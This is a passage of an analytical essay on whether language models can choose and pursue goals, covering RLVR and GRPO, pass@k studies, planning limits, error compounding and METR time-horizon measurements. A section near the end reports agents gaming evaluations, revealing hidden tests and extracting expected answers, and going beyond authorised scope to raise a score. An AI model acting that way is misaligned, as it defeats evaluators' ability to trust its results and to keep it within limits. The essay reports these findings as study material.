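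Patel replied that a prior lets a model get some answers right, which gives later training something to build on. He added that a model can say what it expects a user to answer, if asked. Sutton agreed that it can, but said it isn't surprised by a different answer, in the sense that it doesn't adjust. Patel pointed out that a model working on a mathematics problem may notice that its approach is wrong and start again. His best example was the model that reached gold-medal standard at the IMO, which seems to have had the goal of getting the problems right. In response, Sutton conceded that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he treated mathematics as a special case because it involves computing the consequences of given rules rather than learning how the world works.

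The weak step in the argument is the inference that a model has no prior because it had no truth to check against during pretraining. Someone who has read ten books about chess but never played will probably beat a beginner who hasn't read any, even though they couldn't win or lose while reading. Their reading becomes a prior once the games start, and the evidence suggests that text does the same for a language model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a base model with four billion parameters on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A random guess would be right once in a thousand attempts, while the base model was right in 10% of its attempts. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 19.3%.

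Sutton also made a different argument that is hard to reconcile with the logical one. When Patel asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience, Sutton said that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad but in practice always has been, because researchers become attached to it and lose to people whose methods make better use of growing computing power. This is the thesis of his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". The argument is a forecast based on past cases, and it would be odd for Sutton to need a forecast if text couldn't serve as a prior at all.

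By 2026 Sutton was mostly making the historical argument. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said there was nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and Javed, the co-founder of his new company, Oak Lab, said that pretraining and post-training were fine. They complained that the models then stop learning. Sutton asked what keeps a language model's knowledge correct, and answered that people did a lot of post-training to make sure it was correct, and then froze it. He called language models an amazing breakthrough that covers "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence".

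But he still distinguished mathematics from the world. In games and proofs, people already know how each move changes the situation. Sutton said the field had no example of a system that learned for itself how its actions change the world and then planned with that model. Google DeepMind's MuZero looks like a counterexample. It learned to predict what mattered for its choices in board games and Atari games, and it planned with those predictions. Javed immediately narrowed Sutton's claim to systems that discover their own abstractions.

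### What post-training adds

Sutton's description of a system with no right thing to say fits pretraining. Reinforcement learning adds a score, and the source of that score differs between the two main kinds of reinforcement learning.

In training on human feedback (RLHF), the model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, and human raters choose the one they prefer. Raters are too slow to score every answer that the training needs, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a number $r$, usually on the assumption that

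$$P(\text{a rater prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training usually also penalizes drifting too far from the original model, partly because the reward model's mistakes can give a poor answer a high score.

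RLVR replaces the raters and the reward model with a check for correctness. In the standard version, which Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a program returns 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 if it isn't, sometimes with a bonus for following a required format. *K2-Think* (2025), an open reasoning system, was trained this way on nearly 92,000 problems from mathematics, coding, science, logic, simulation and table reading.

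| | Human feedback (RLHF) | Verifiable rewards (RLVR) |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Prompts of almost any kind | Problems with an answer key or tests |
| What gets a score | The whole answer | The final result, sometimes also its format |
| What produces the score | A model of the raters' preferences | Usually a program |
| What training adjusts | The language model's weights | The language model's weights |
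| Who decided what earns reward | Raters, following the developer's guidelines | Whoever wrote the problems, answers and tests |

### One step of RLVR

Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and the answer key contains 408. The model makes four attempts. A widely used algorithm called GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation:

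$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

With one success in four, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433.

| Attempt | Working | Reward | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17×20 = 340, 17×4 = 68, 340+68 = 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 17×20 = 340, 17×4 = 64, 340+64 = 404 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 17×20 = 340, 17×4 = 68, 340+68 = 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 16×24 = 384, 384+17 = 401 | 0 | −0.58 |

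The algorithm then makes every token in the first attempt more probable and every token in the other three less probable, in proportion to these numbers. Attempts 1 to 3 begin with the same step, 17×20 = 340, so that step gets a net push of 1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58 = +0.58 (after rounding). The step 17×4 = 68 gets +1.15, and the mistaken 17×4 = 64 gets −0.58. So training favors the correct steps over the wrong ones, although the program checked only the final answers. This doesn't always work. The step 16×24 = 384 in attempt 4 is correct, but it becomes less probable because no successful attempt contains it.

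A person chose the problem and supplied the number 408, but nobody told the model to split 24 into 20 and 4. The model could learn from the problem only because some of its four attempts were right and others were wrong. If all four had failed, every reward would have equaled the average and every $A_i$ would have been zero.

### Whether the reward creates ability or selects it

If a model can learn only from its own successes, RLVR might just make it better at finding solutions it could already reach after pretraining. A sceptic could then defend premise 5 of the argument, that more training of this kind can't produce general intelligence, by saying that human text still limits what the model can do.

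Yue and colleagues tested this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If the chance per attempt is $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A problem that a model solves once in 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. Average pass@1 and average pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these figures to 80% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 40%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

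That is roughly what they found in mathematics, coding and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, improved the results at every $k$. Yue and colleagues concluded that the RLVR methods of the time didn't produce new reasoning. They left open whether more training, or training in which the model interacts with an environment over many turns, would do so.

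One objection is that a base model given 256 attempts may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also right, and on that measure training helped at every number of attempts. But lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. The base models also overtook the trained ones in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

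Another objection is that an average hides gains on some problems behind losses on others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed the problems that a seven-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, pass@1 on two benchmarks barely moved (from 37.3% to 37.7%), while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains that if a model rarely solves a problem, training can commit it to a wrong approach before it has sampled the right one.

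Chen and colleagues then concentrated training on the problems the model still failed. On the 30 AIME problems from 2025, the model they trained this way solved 19 within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the base model and 14 after ordinary GRPO. The gain of three problems over the base model is small, and on the other three benchmarks their method only about matched the base model at 256 attempts. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a solution is out of reach, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

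The clearest evidence that training can go further comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted Manufactoria, a puzzle game about sorting robots, and invented a programming syntax for it so that no model could have seen solutions in that form. A model with four billion parameters solved none of the test problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass-or-fail reward did nothing, for the same reason as in the arithmetic example. They then rewarded the model for the share of tests each program passed. It improved a little but stalled after about 100 steps, with hardly any complete solutions. When they continued training it with the pass-or-fail reward, the share of complete solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

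Longer training also helped in another experiment, though less. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found that a short run mostly taught a small model to put its answers in the format the grader expected. The share of answers in that format rose from 9% to 53%, while accuracy under a grader that ignored format changed much less. After 2,000 further steps, accuracy under the grader that ignored format rose from 30% to 41%. In a separate test on grade-school problems, a trained model solved 29 that a base model got wrong at first. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, which isn't surprising, since nearly a quarter of its single attempts were right.

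Creating an ability is also hard to distinguish from selecting an existing one when a solution has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a solution falls exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it about once in 13. A model that has only become more reliable at steps it already knew can therefore solve problems that were practically impossible for it before.

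In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the dispute has no general answer because the result depends on what the model can already do. RL makes complete solutions more common if the model sometimes produces them, but it may have nothing to reward if the model knows every step and never combines them. In her experiments with three small models, some that had mastered every step still failed to improve, but a modest number of worked examples showing how to combine the steps was enough for RL to start working. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that RL can teach behaviour that a base model almost never shows if the reward is correct and frequent enough. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that when none of the attempts at a problem are correct, some outside structure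 is needed before reward can help.

So the strict claim that RL only selects is wrong, but selection seems to be most of what ordinary RLVR does in published experiments. When training took a model well beyond its base model, researchers had usually added partial credit, worked examples or a better order of problems. It isn't clear how far these findings apply to the leading commercial systems. The largest models in Yue and colleagues' study had 32 billion parameters, and most of the later experiments used models of one to eight billion and much less training than a large company can afford.

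### Pursuing a goal and choosing the steps

The weakest kind of direction is pursuing a goal that somebody else has set. Whether RL creates abilities or selects them doesn't matter much here, because a model that gets twice as many competition problems right is better at reaching the goal either way. A finished model normally receives no reward while people use it, but it keeps the habits that earned reward in training, and the prompt sets the problem. So premise 3 (no right output) doesn't follow from premise 2 (no goal). Keeping to a goal over hours or days of work is a harder test.

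There is also good evidence for the next kind, choosing the steps. Zhang and colleagues gave a base model and its RL-trained version the same unfinished solution and compared the next token each ranked highest. They then had the base model write solutions, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two differed, which was about 4% of the time. This raised the base model's accuracy on the AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the improvement from training, and nearly doubled the length of its solutions.

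Part of the effect came from making the base model begin with "Alright", as its trained version always did, which raised accuracy to 13.2%. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a stronger effect from fixing the first two tokens, which can bring a base model close to its trained counterpart. On the AIME problems, the later choices contributed more. They had to be the trained model's choices, because using the base model's most probable token at those points gave only 14.7%. In one example, the trained model checked whether two families of solutions overlapped, and the base model didn't. The reward depended on the final answer and didn't specify that check.

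The ability to choose steps carries over unevenly to new problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3×5+7 for 22. After RL, the model could handle more numbers than it had trained on and arrangements of operations it hadn't seen, though some arrangements remained difficult. But in *OMEGA* (2025), a model that had learned pairs of mathematical skills separately, often with more than 69% accuracy, scored near zero on most problems that combined them. Sun and colleagues had better results with combined skills in programming, but their models did worst on problems that needed a qualitatively different idea.

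### Choosing the goal

None of these experiments bears on the strongest kind of direction, because people chose every problem and wrote every reward.

A defender of the models can reply that people didn't choose their basic drives either, since evolution gave them hunger, pain and curiosity. Sutton can hardly object, because he told Patel that the reward is arbitrary. For a chess program it is winning, for a squirrel it is perhaps getting nuts, and for animals in general it is avoiding pain and getting pleasure. He would add a reward for understanding the environment better. On this account, an intelligent system needs a goal but doesn't need to have chosen it. So if a company wrote a model's reward, that doesn't by itself show that the model lacks goals.

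Pain and pleasure differ from verifiable rewards in scope. They apply to nearly everything an animal does, including things no ancestor ever did, and they last for life. A verifiable reward applies only where somebody has written a test, and it usually stops when training does. People also turn general drives into specific aims. Patel gave the example of a founder who may wait ten years for a start-up to succeed. Sutton's explanation was that a learner can keep a running prediction of the final outcome, called a value function, and treat any rise in that prediction as a reward for the step that caused it. GRPO has no such prediction and gives every token in an attempt the same score. PPO, an older algorithm, has one, but Yue and colleagues found little difference between the two on mathematics problems. Those problems take minutes, so the result is weak evidence about a ten-year project.

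Somebody has to write the reward, and for open-ended work this is still difficult. A reward model trained on human preferences can score an essay or a business plan, but only by predicting how much people will approve of it. Javed sees the same dependence on people in synthetic training data, and asked on the Sequoia Capital podcast who would generate it if all the engineers went on vacation. Human approval is a crude guide to good work, but so are people's innate drives, so the comparison with people doesn't show that a precise reward is necessary. However, people can notice that they are pursuing the wrong thing and change course, while in these experiments only the researchers could change the reward.

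A rising score doesn't show that a reward is good. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, even random rewards can improve results on a narrow set of problems if the model already gives the right answers a high probability. The small model that Du and colleagues studied learned the answer format long before its reasoning improved. In the robot puzzle, rewarding the share of tests passed produced programs that passed some tests but hardly ever all of them. Sun and colleagues could fix this by switching to a strict test of complete success, but a developer who wants a model to choose worthwhile research problems has no such test.

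## Whether models plan and hold a goal over long tasks

A model that can pursue a given goal for a minute may still lose track of it over several hours. Language models produce output one token at a time. Critics have argued that the models therefore can't look ahead, and that their mistakes must accumulate until any long task fails.

### Planning before writing

A puzzle in Bachmann and Nagarajan's *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) isolates the ability to look ahead. Several paths of equal length lead out from a centre. The model receives a list of all the links in random order, together with the end point of one path, and has to write out that path from the centre. If the paths are A–D–K–P, A–F–B–T and A–H–M–C, and the end point is T, the answer is A, F, B, T. Choosing F requires looking ahead, because F differs from D and H only in where it leads. After F, there is only one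 link to follow at each step, so the rest is trivial.

Next-token training shows the model the correct path so far at every step, which is called teacher forcing. The model can therefore learn to write B after F, and T after B, by following the only link onwards. That leaves only the choice of F to teach it to look ahead, and in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments that wasn't enough. The model goes wrong at the first step, so the failure isn't an accumulation of errors. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that no program wrapped around such a model can extract a plan that it never learned to make.

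Models learn to plan ahead to some extent from ordinary writing. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the internal activity of one of the company's models while it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, this activity already represented a candidate for the line's last word. When the researchers suppressed that candidate, the model wrote a different line that ended in a different rhyme.

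The path puzzle is also partly learnable. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, asked models only for the first point on the right path, and trained each model on paths of a single length. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, learned to look three steps ahead. GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B reached five steps after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4 reached seven with solved examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off. These figures are generous, because a model passed if it did detectably better than chance with any one of the five numbers of paths tested. Far larger models could handle more paths at once but looked only a few steps further ahead.

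The models could carry out longer searches than they could learn from scratch. Language models trained on paths of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but those trained on five-step paths could handle up to eight. Earlier researchers had taught small transformers at least 15 steps by mixing short paths with long ones. As in RLVR, a model learns little from a problem it never gets right, but it can learn from easier versions first. Ordinary text probably mixes easy and hard examples of many kinds of lookahead, which may be why a model can learn to plan a rhyme.

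Depth stopped being an obstacle once the models could write down their steps. After only 20 training updates on written searches that worked backwards from the end point, they solved paths of 20 steps, the longest that Xu and colleagues tried. Writing out steps also makes a difference on more ordinary questions. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures performance on 43 benchmarks without chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Without it, GPT-5.5 is right half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. For frontier models, this length has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

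*Popping the AGI Bubble*, a sceptical blog post, says that models can't think about a problem before committing to specific text. This is roughly true of long plans made in a single pass through the network. But a model can write out a plan and abandon it if it fails, as Patel pointed out to Sutton.

### Whether errors must compound

The same post repeats an argument of LeCun's, that errors accumulate exponentially because each token depends on all the earlier ones. If each step goes wrong with probability $e$, and an answer has $n$ steps, then

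$$P(\text{no error}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%.

Errors do build up roughly like this when a model works through a long calculation alone. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests the idea on several tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. The models were given an explicit rule for finding each move. Their accuracy fell as the tasks got longer, in the way it would if small random errors were accumulating, and the paper attributes the decline to those errors instead of a failure of reasoning.

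This casts doubt on a well-known result in which leading reasoning models solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more. A puzzle with $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong would solve six disks (63 moves) 53% of the time and ten disks (1,023 moves) 0.003% of the time. It would seem to lose the ability suddenly, even though its accuracy on each move had not changed.

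LeCun's conclusion also depends on the formula's assumptions that every error is fatal and that errors are independent. But a coding agent's mistake, like a programmer's, is often harmless if a test catches it and the agent fixes it. Errors can also be concentrated in a few answers. If a model makes ten mistakes in one out of every ten 100-step answers and none in the other nine, its average error rate is 1% per step, yet 90% of its answers contain no mistakes.

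Even if every error is fatal, repeated attempts can make errors much rarer. Suppose a system makes three independent attempts at each step and takes the majority answer. At worst, it goes wrong when at least two attempts are wrong, which has a probability of

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 \approx 0.03\%$$

for an error rate of 1%. The chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake rises from 37% to about 97%.

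Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this much further. They solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model dealt with a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. Software collected answers until one of them was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong ones agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

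$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If each answer has a 99% chance of being right, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives a 99% chance. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write out long reasoning. Its short answers were wrong about once in a thousand times, so a lead of three was enough, and the solution contained no errors.

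The task suited the method unusually well. The prompt included the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. The position of the disks contained everything that mattered about earlier moves, so the model didn't need a record of them. Each step had one right answer, so the software could count identical answers as votes. The errors were also nearly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. On the full task some steps were harder, and one took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce shared errors, the software threw out answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

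Most long jobs lack several of these advantages. Two good designs for a computer program will rarely match word for word, so someone or something has to judge whether they count as the same vote. If most attempts share a mistake, voting selects it. Asking for several moves in each call doesn't solve the problem either, because the chance that long answers match exactly shrinks quickly and the cost rises exponentially. A model that works on each step in isolation, seeing only the current position, also can't go back and repair an earlier mistake, which *LEAD* (2026) calls the no-recovery bottleneck.

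The experiment shows that an error-prone model can complete a very long task. It isn't evidence that a model can decide how to do one, because the strategy in the prompt determined every move.

### How long a task models can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of performance on long tasks. It pays skilled professionals to do each task and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts the task, usually in six runs. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rates to predict how often it will succeed at tasks of a given length, measured by the time professionals need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. METR's public table, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. tdo (2025),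 in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's 80% figure for the same model as 25 minutes.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio of 80% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | about 4 hours | unknown |

METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is imprecise. The shorter horizons seem fairly stable. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, the new values were generally within the margins of error of the old ones.

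The two hours in a two-hour time horizon is how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. An agent with this horizon can't be assumed to do half of everything a professional does in two hours, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear instructions, and can be graded by a program. The professionals also started without background knowledge of the particular tasks, as a new employee would. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it graded their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

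However, METR does try to measure tasks whose steps depend on one another. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals another problem that you can understand only if you remember what you have already tried. An agent that forgot its goal every few minutes would do badly on such tasks.

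Results from everyday work are less impressive. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents. At an 80% success rate, the agents could do tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Projections from benchmark scores were 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled people, and a specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster. That would still leave a factor of three or four. The most likely reason is that real tasks are messier than tests with automatic grading, though the people who assign them may also explain them badly.

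### Why success falls with length

If LeCun's formula described agents, their success would fall with length in a particular way. A task of twice the length would involve twice as many chances to fail, and the success rate would be the square of what it was before. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents do behave roughly like this, with a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. The 80% and 50% horizons then have a fixed ratio:

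$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured ratio is 15/59, or 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise in the data. GPT-5 is further off, since a constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at 44 minutes and the measured figure is 25. A ratio below 0.32 means that success falls quickly at first and more slowly later, so an agent does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant failure rate would predict from its 50% horizon.

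In February 2026 Ord withdrew his hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$, and $s$ sets the scale. If $k$ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if $k$ is below 1, it falls as $t$ grows. Hamilton estimated $k$ at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord took this to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. On this reading, people with the same 50% horizon as an agent would succeed more often than the agent on very long tasks, but less often on very short ones.

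But the same curve can arise even if the failure rate never changes during a task. Suppose the rate is constant within each task, but half of all tasks are easy for their length, so that an agent has a 50% chance of lasting 400 minutes, and half are hard, with a 50% chance of lasting 40 minutes. Across all tasks, the agent's success rate is 80% at about 25 minutes and 50% at about 104 minutes, so the ratio of the two times is about 0.25. The agent does better on long tasks than expected because nearly all its successes on them come from the easy kind. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

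GPT-5's results suggest that such differences are large. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. So its overall success rate of one half depends mostly on which tasks it can do, and much less on the chance that something goes wrong on a particular attempt.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a success curve of this kind can't show whether the failure rate changes during a task, however much data it uses. A failure rate that rises during each task can produce the same curve as one that stays constant. Repeated runs provide more information. If the rate is constant, two successful runs of a one-hour task should be as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task, because both involve two hours of work at the same failure rate. If the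 rate falls during a task, the two short runs should be less likely to both succeed, because they include the first hour twice, and failure is most likely then. If the rate rises, they should be more likely to both succeed.

In METR's run-level data, Zhao found no model whose results clearly pointed to a falling failure rate. In the older version of the data, the results for the five leading models pointed to a rising one. In the newer version, the conclusion depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. Zhao's test assumes that a two-hour task resembles a one-hour task that continues, and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. An apparent rise in the failure rate could just mean that the time a human needs is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model. So falling success on longer tasks does not by itself support the sceptics' argument that errors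 compound. Testing whether they do would require experiments that vary the length of a single task.

The uncertainty matters most for work that needs high reliability. Under a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or two minutes for GPT-5. Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's, but its 99% horizon is a twentieth as long. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

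### Keeping to a goal

An agent can fail a long task without losing sight of its goal, for instance because the task is too hard. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind tried to distinguish a lack of ability from a failure to pursue the goal. They measured how well models did on the parts of a task and used this to estimate how well they would do on the whole task if they fully applied those abilities. Most models did worse than the estimate, so they weren't making full use of the abilities they had shown on the parts.

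Another 2025 experiment gave agents a goal in their instructions and then put them in situations that favoured a competing goal. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its original goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. Every model drifted to some degree, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the earlier text as that text got longer.

In longer runs, agents have sometimes drifted away from their task altogether. In the original version of Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Andon Labs, agents ran a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock and setting prices. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong. Agents lost track of orders or got delivery dates wrong, and some then fell into repetitive loops that had little to do with the business. They rarely recovered from these loops. The breakdowns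 didn't coincide with the model's input filling up, so running out of memory doesn't explain them.

These results all come from models more than a year old, and METR's horizons have grown a great deal since. But a final success rate doesn't show when an agent gave up. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measures this more directly by recording the step at which each agent first takes an action that ends a 20-step episode. Researchers can then compare the risk of stopping from one step to the next, which they can't do with METR's curve.

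Agents can also pursue a score while ignoring the purpose behind it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated these runs. METR also reported in August 2026 that agents under evaluation in July had gone beyond their authorised scope in pursuit of a score. These agents showed direction in the sense that they pursued a given goal and chose the steps towards it, including steps the evaluators had ruled out. This doesn't show that agents choose their own goals, because the evaluation supplied the score.

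What agents do without an assigned task is a better test of that. In a small 2025 experiment of 18 runs, a researcher gave agents based on six models a memory but no task and left them running. Some agents invented projects and worked on them over many cycles, while others investigated their own thinking or wrote about their own nature. So the agents settled on something to pursue, but the surrounding software kept prompting them to continue. Some models also chose the same kind of activity in every run, which looks more like a habit from training than a judgement about what was worth doing.

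METR has since begun to test such judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models remained weaker at work that called for judgement. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR had them design new evaluations of AI systems, which involves deciding what is worth measuring, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

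## Who directs and filters when models do research

The METR staff who rejected those evaluations were doing a supervisor's job. This job is hard to hand over in research because the answer isn't in the training text and there is usually no answer key to check it against. Research involves choosing a problem, proposing answers and rejecting the wrong ones. People used to do all of this. Models now propose many of the answers and programs reject many of the wrong ones, but the division of labour varies a lot between cases.

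### Program search

FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in January 2024, was an early success. One of the problems it worked on resembles the card game Set. It concerns points whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of these points that contains no line, and mathematicians want to know how large one can be. With four coordinates, the largest has 20 of the 81 points. With eight, the largest known set had 496 of the 6,561 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

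People chose this problem and wrote a program that builds a set one point at a time. The language model only rewrote the function that decides which point to try next, and an automatic evaluator recorded the size of the set each version produced. Checking a set is easy because any two points determine the one point that would complete a line with them. For a set of 512 points, it is enough to confirm that the completing point is missing for each of the 130,816 pairs. A search like this takes around a million samples from the model, and nearly all of them are worthless.

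AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, can rewrite a whole program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains the procedure. A programmer supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator. The system picks earlier programs from a database and prompts language models to change them. The evaluator scores the new versions, and only the best correct ones go back into the database for the next round. In 2025 its developers reported that, on a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

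*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a variation in which AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a solution instead of evolving the solution itself. The evaluator gives each program a fixed amount of time and scores it by the best construction it finds.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the aim of such systems as

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} V(p)$$

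where $p$ is a candidate program and $V$ is the evaluator's score. The language model supplies the candidates, but people usually supply $V$, so the method reaches only those fields in which somebody can write one. Writing $V$ can also take a great deal of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that guided it towards valid solutions. For example, if an evaluator for packing circles into a box tolerates tiny overlaps, the search will tend to find packings that exploit them.

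Later systems divide the work the same way. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, tests whether smaller models can propose the programs, using mostly problems from AlphaEvolve's list.

### A list of open problems fixed in advance

An evaluator such as a proof checker can establish that a result is right without establishing that it is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing research that Bloom had missed.

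In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten new results by GPT-6 Astra, with proofs in Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes the arguments to the system. OpenAI staff helped write the manuscripts and the Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* pointed out that the company didn't say how many attempts had failed, though OpenAI's Noam Brown had acknowledged failures on other major problems. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the system succeeded in ten of 20 attempts or ten of 2,000.

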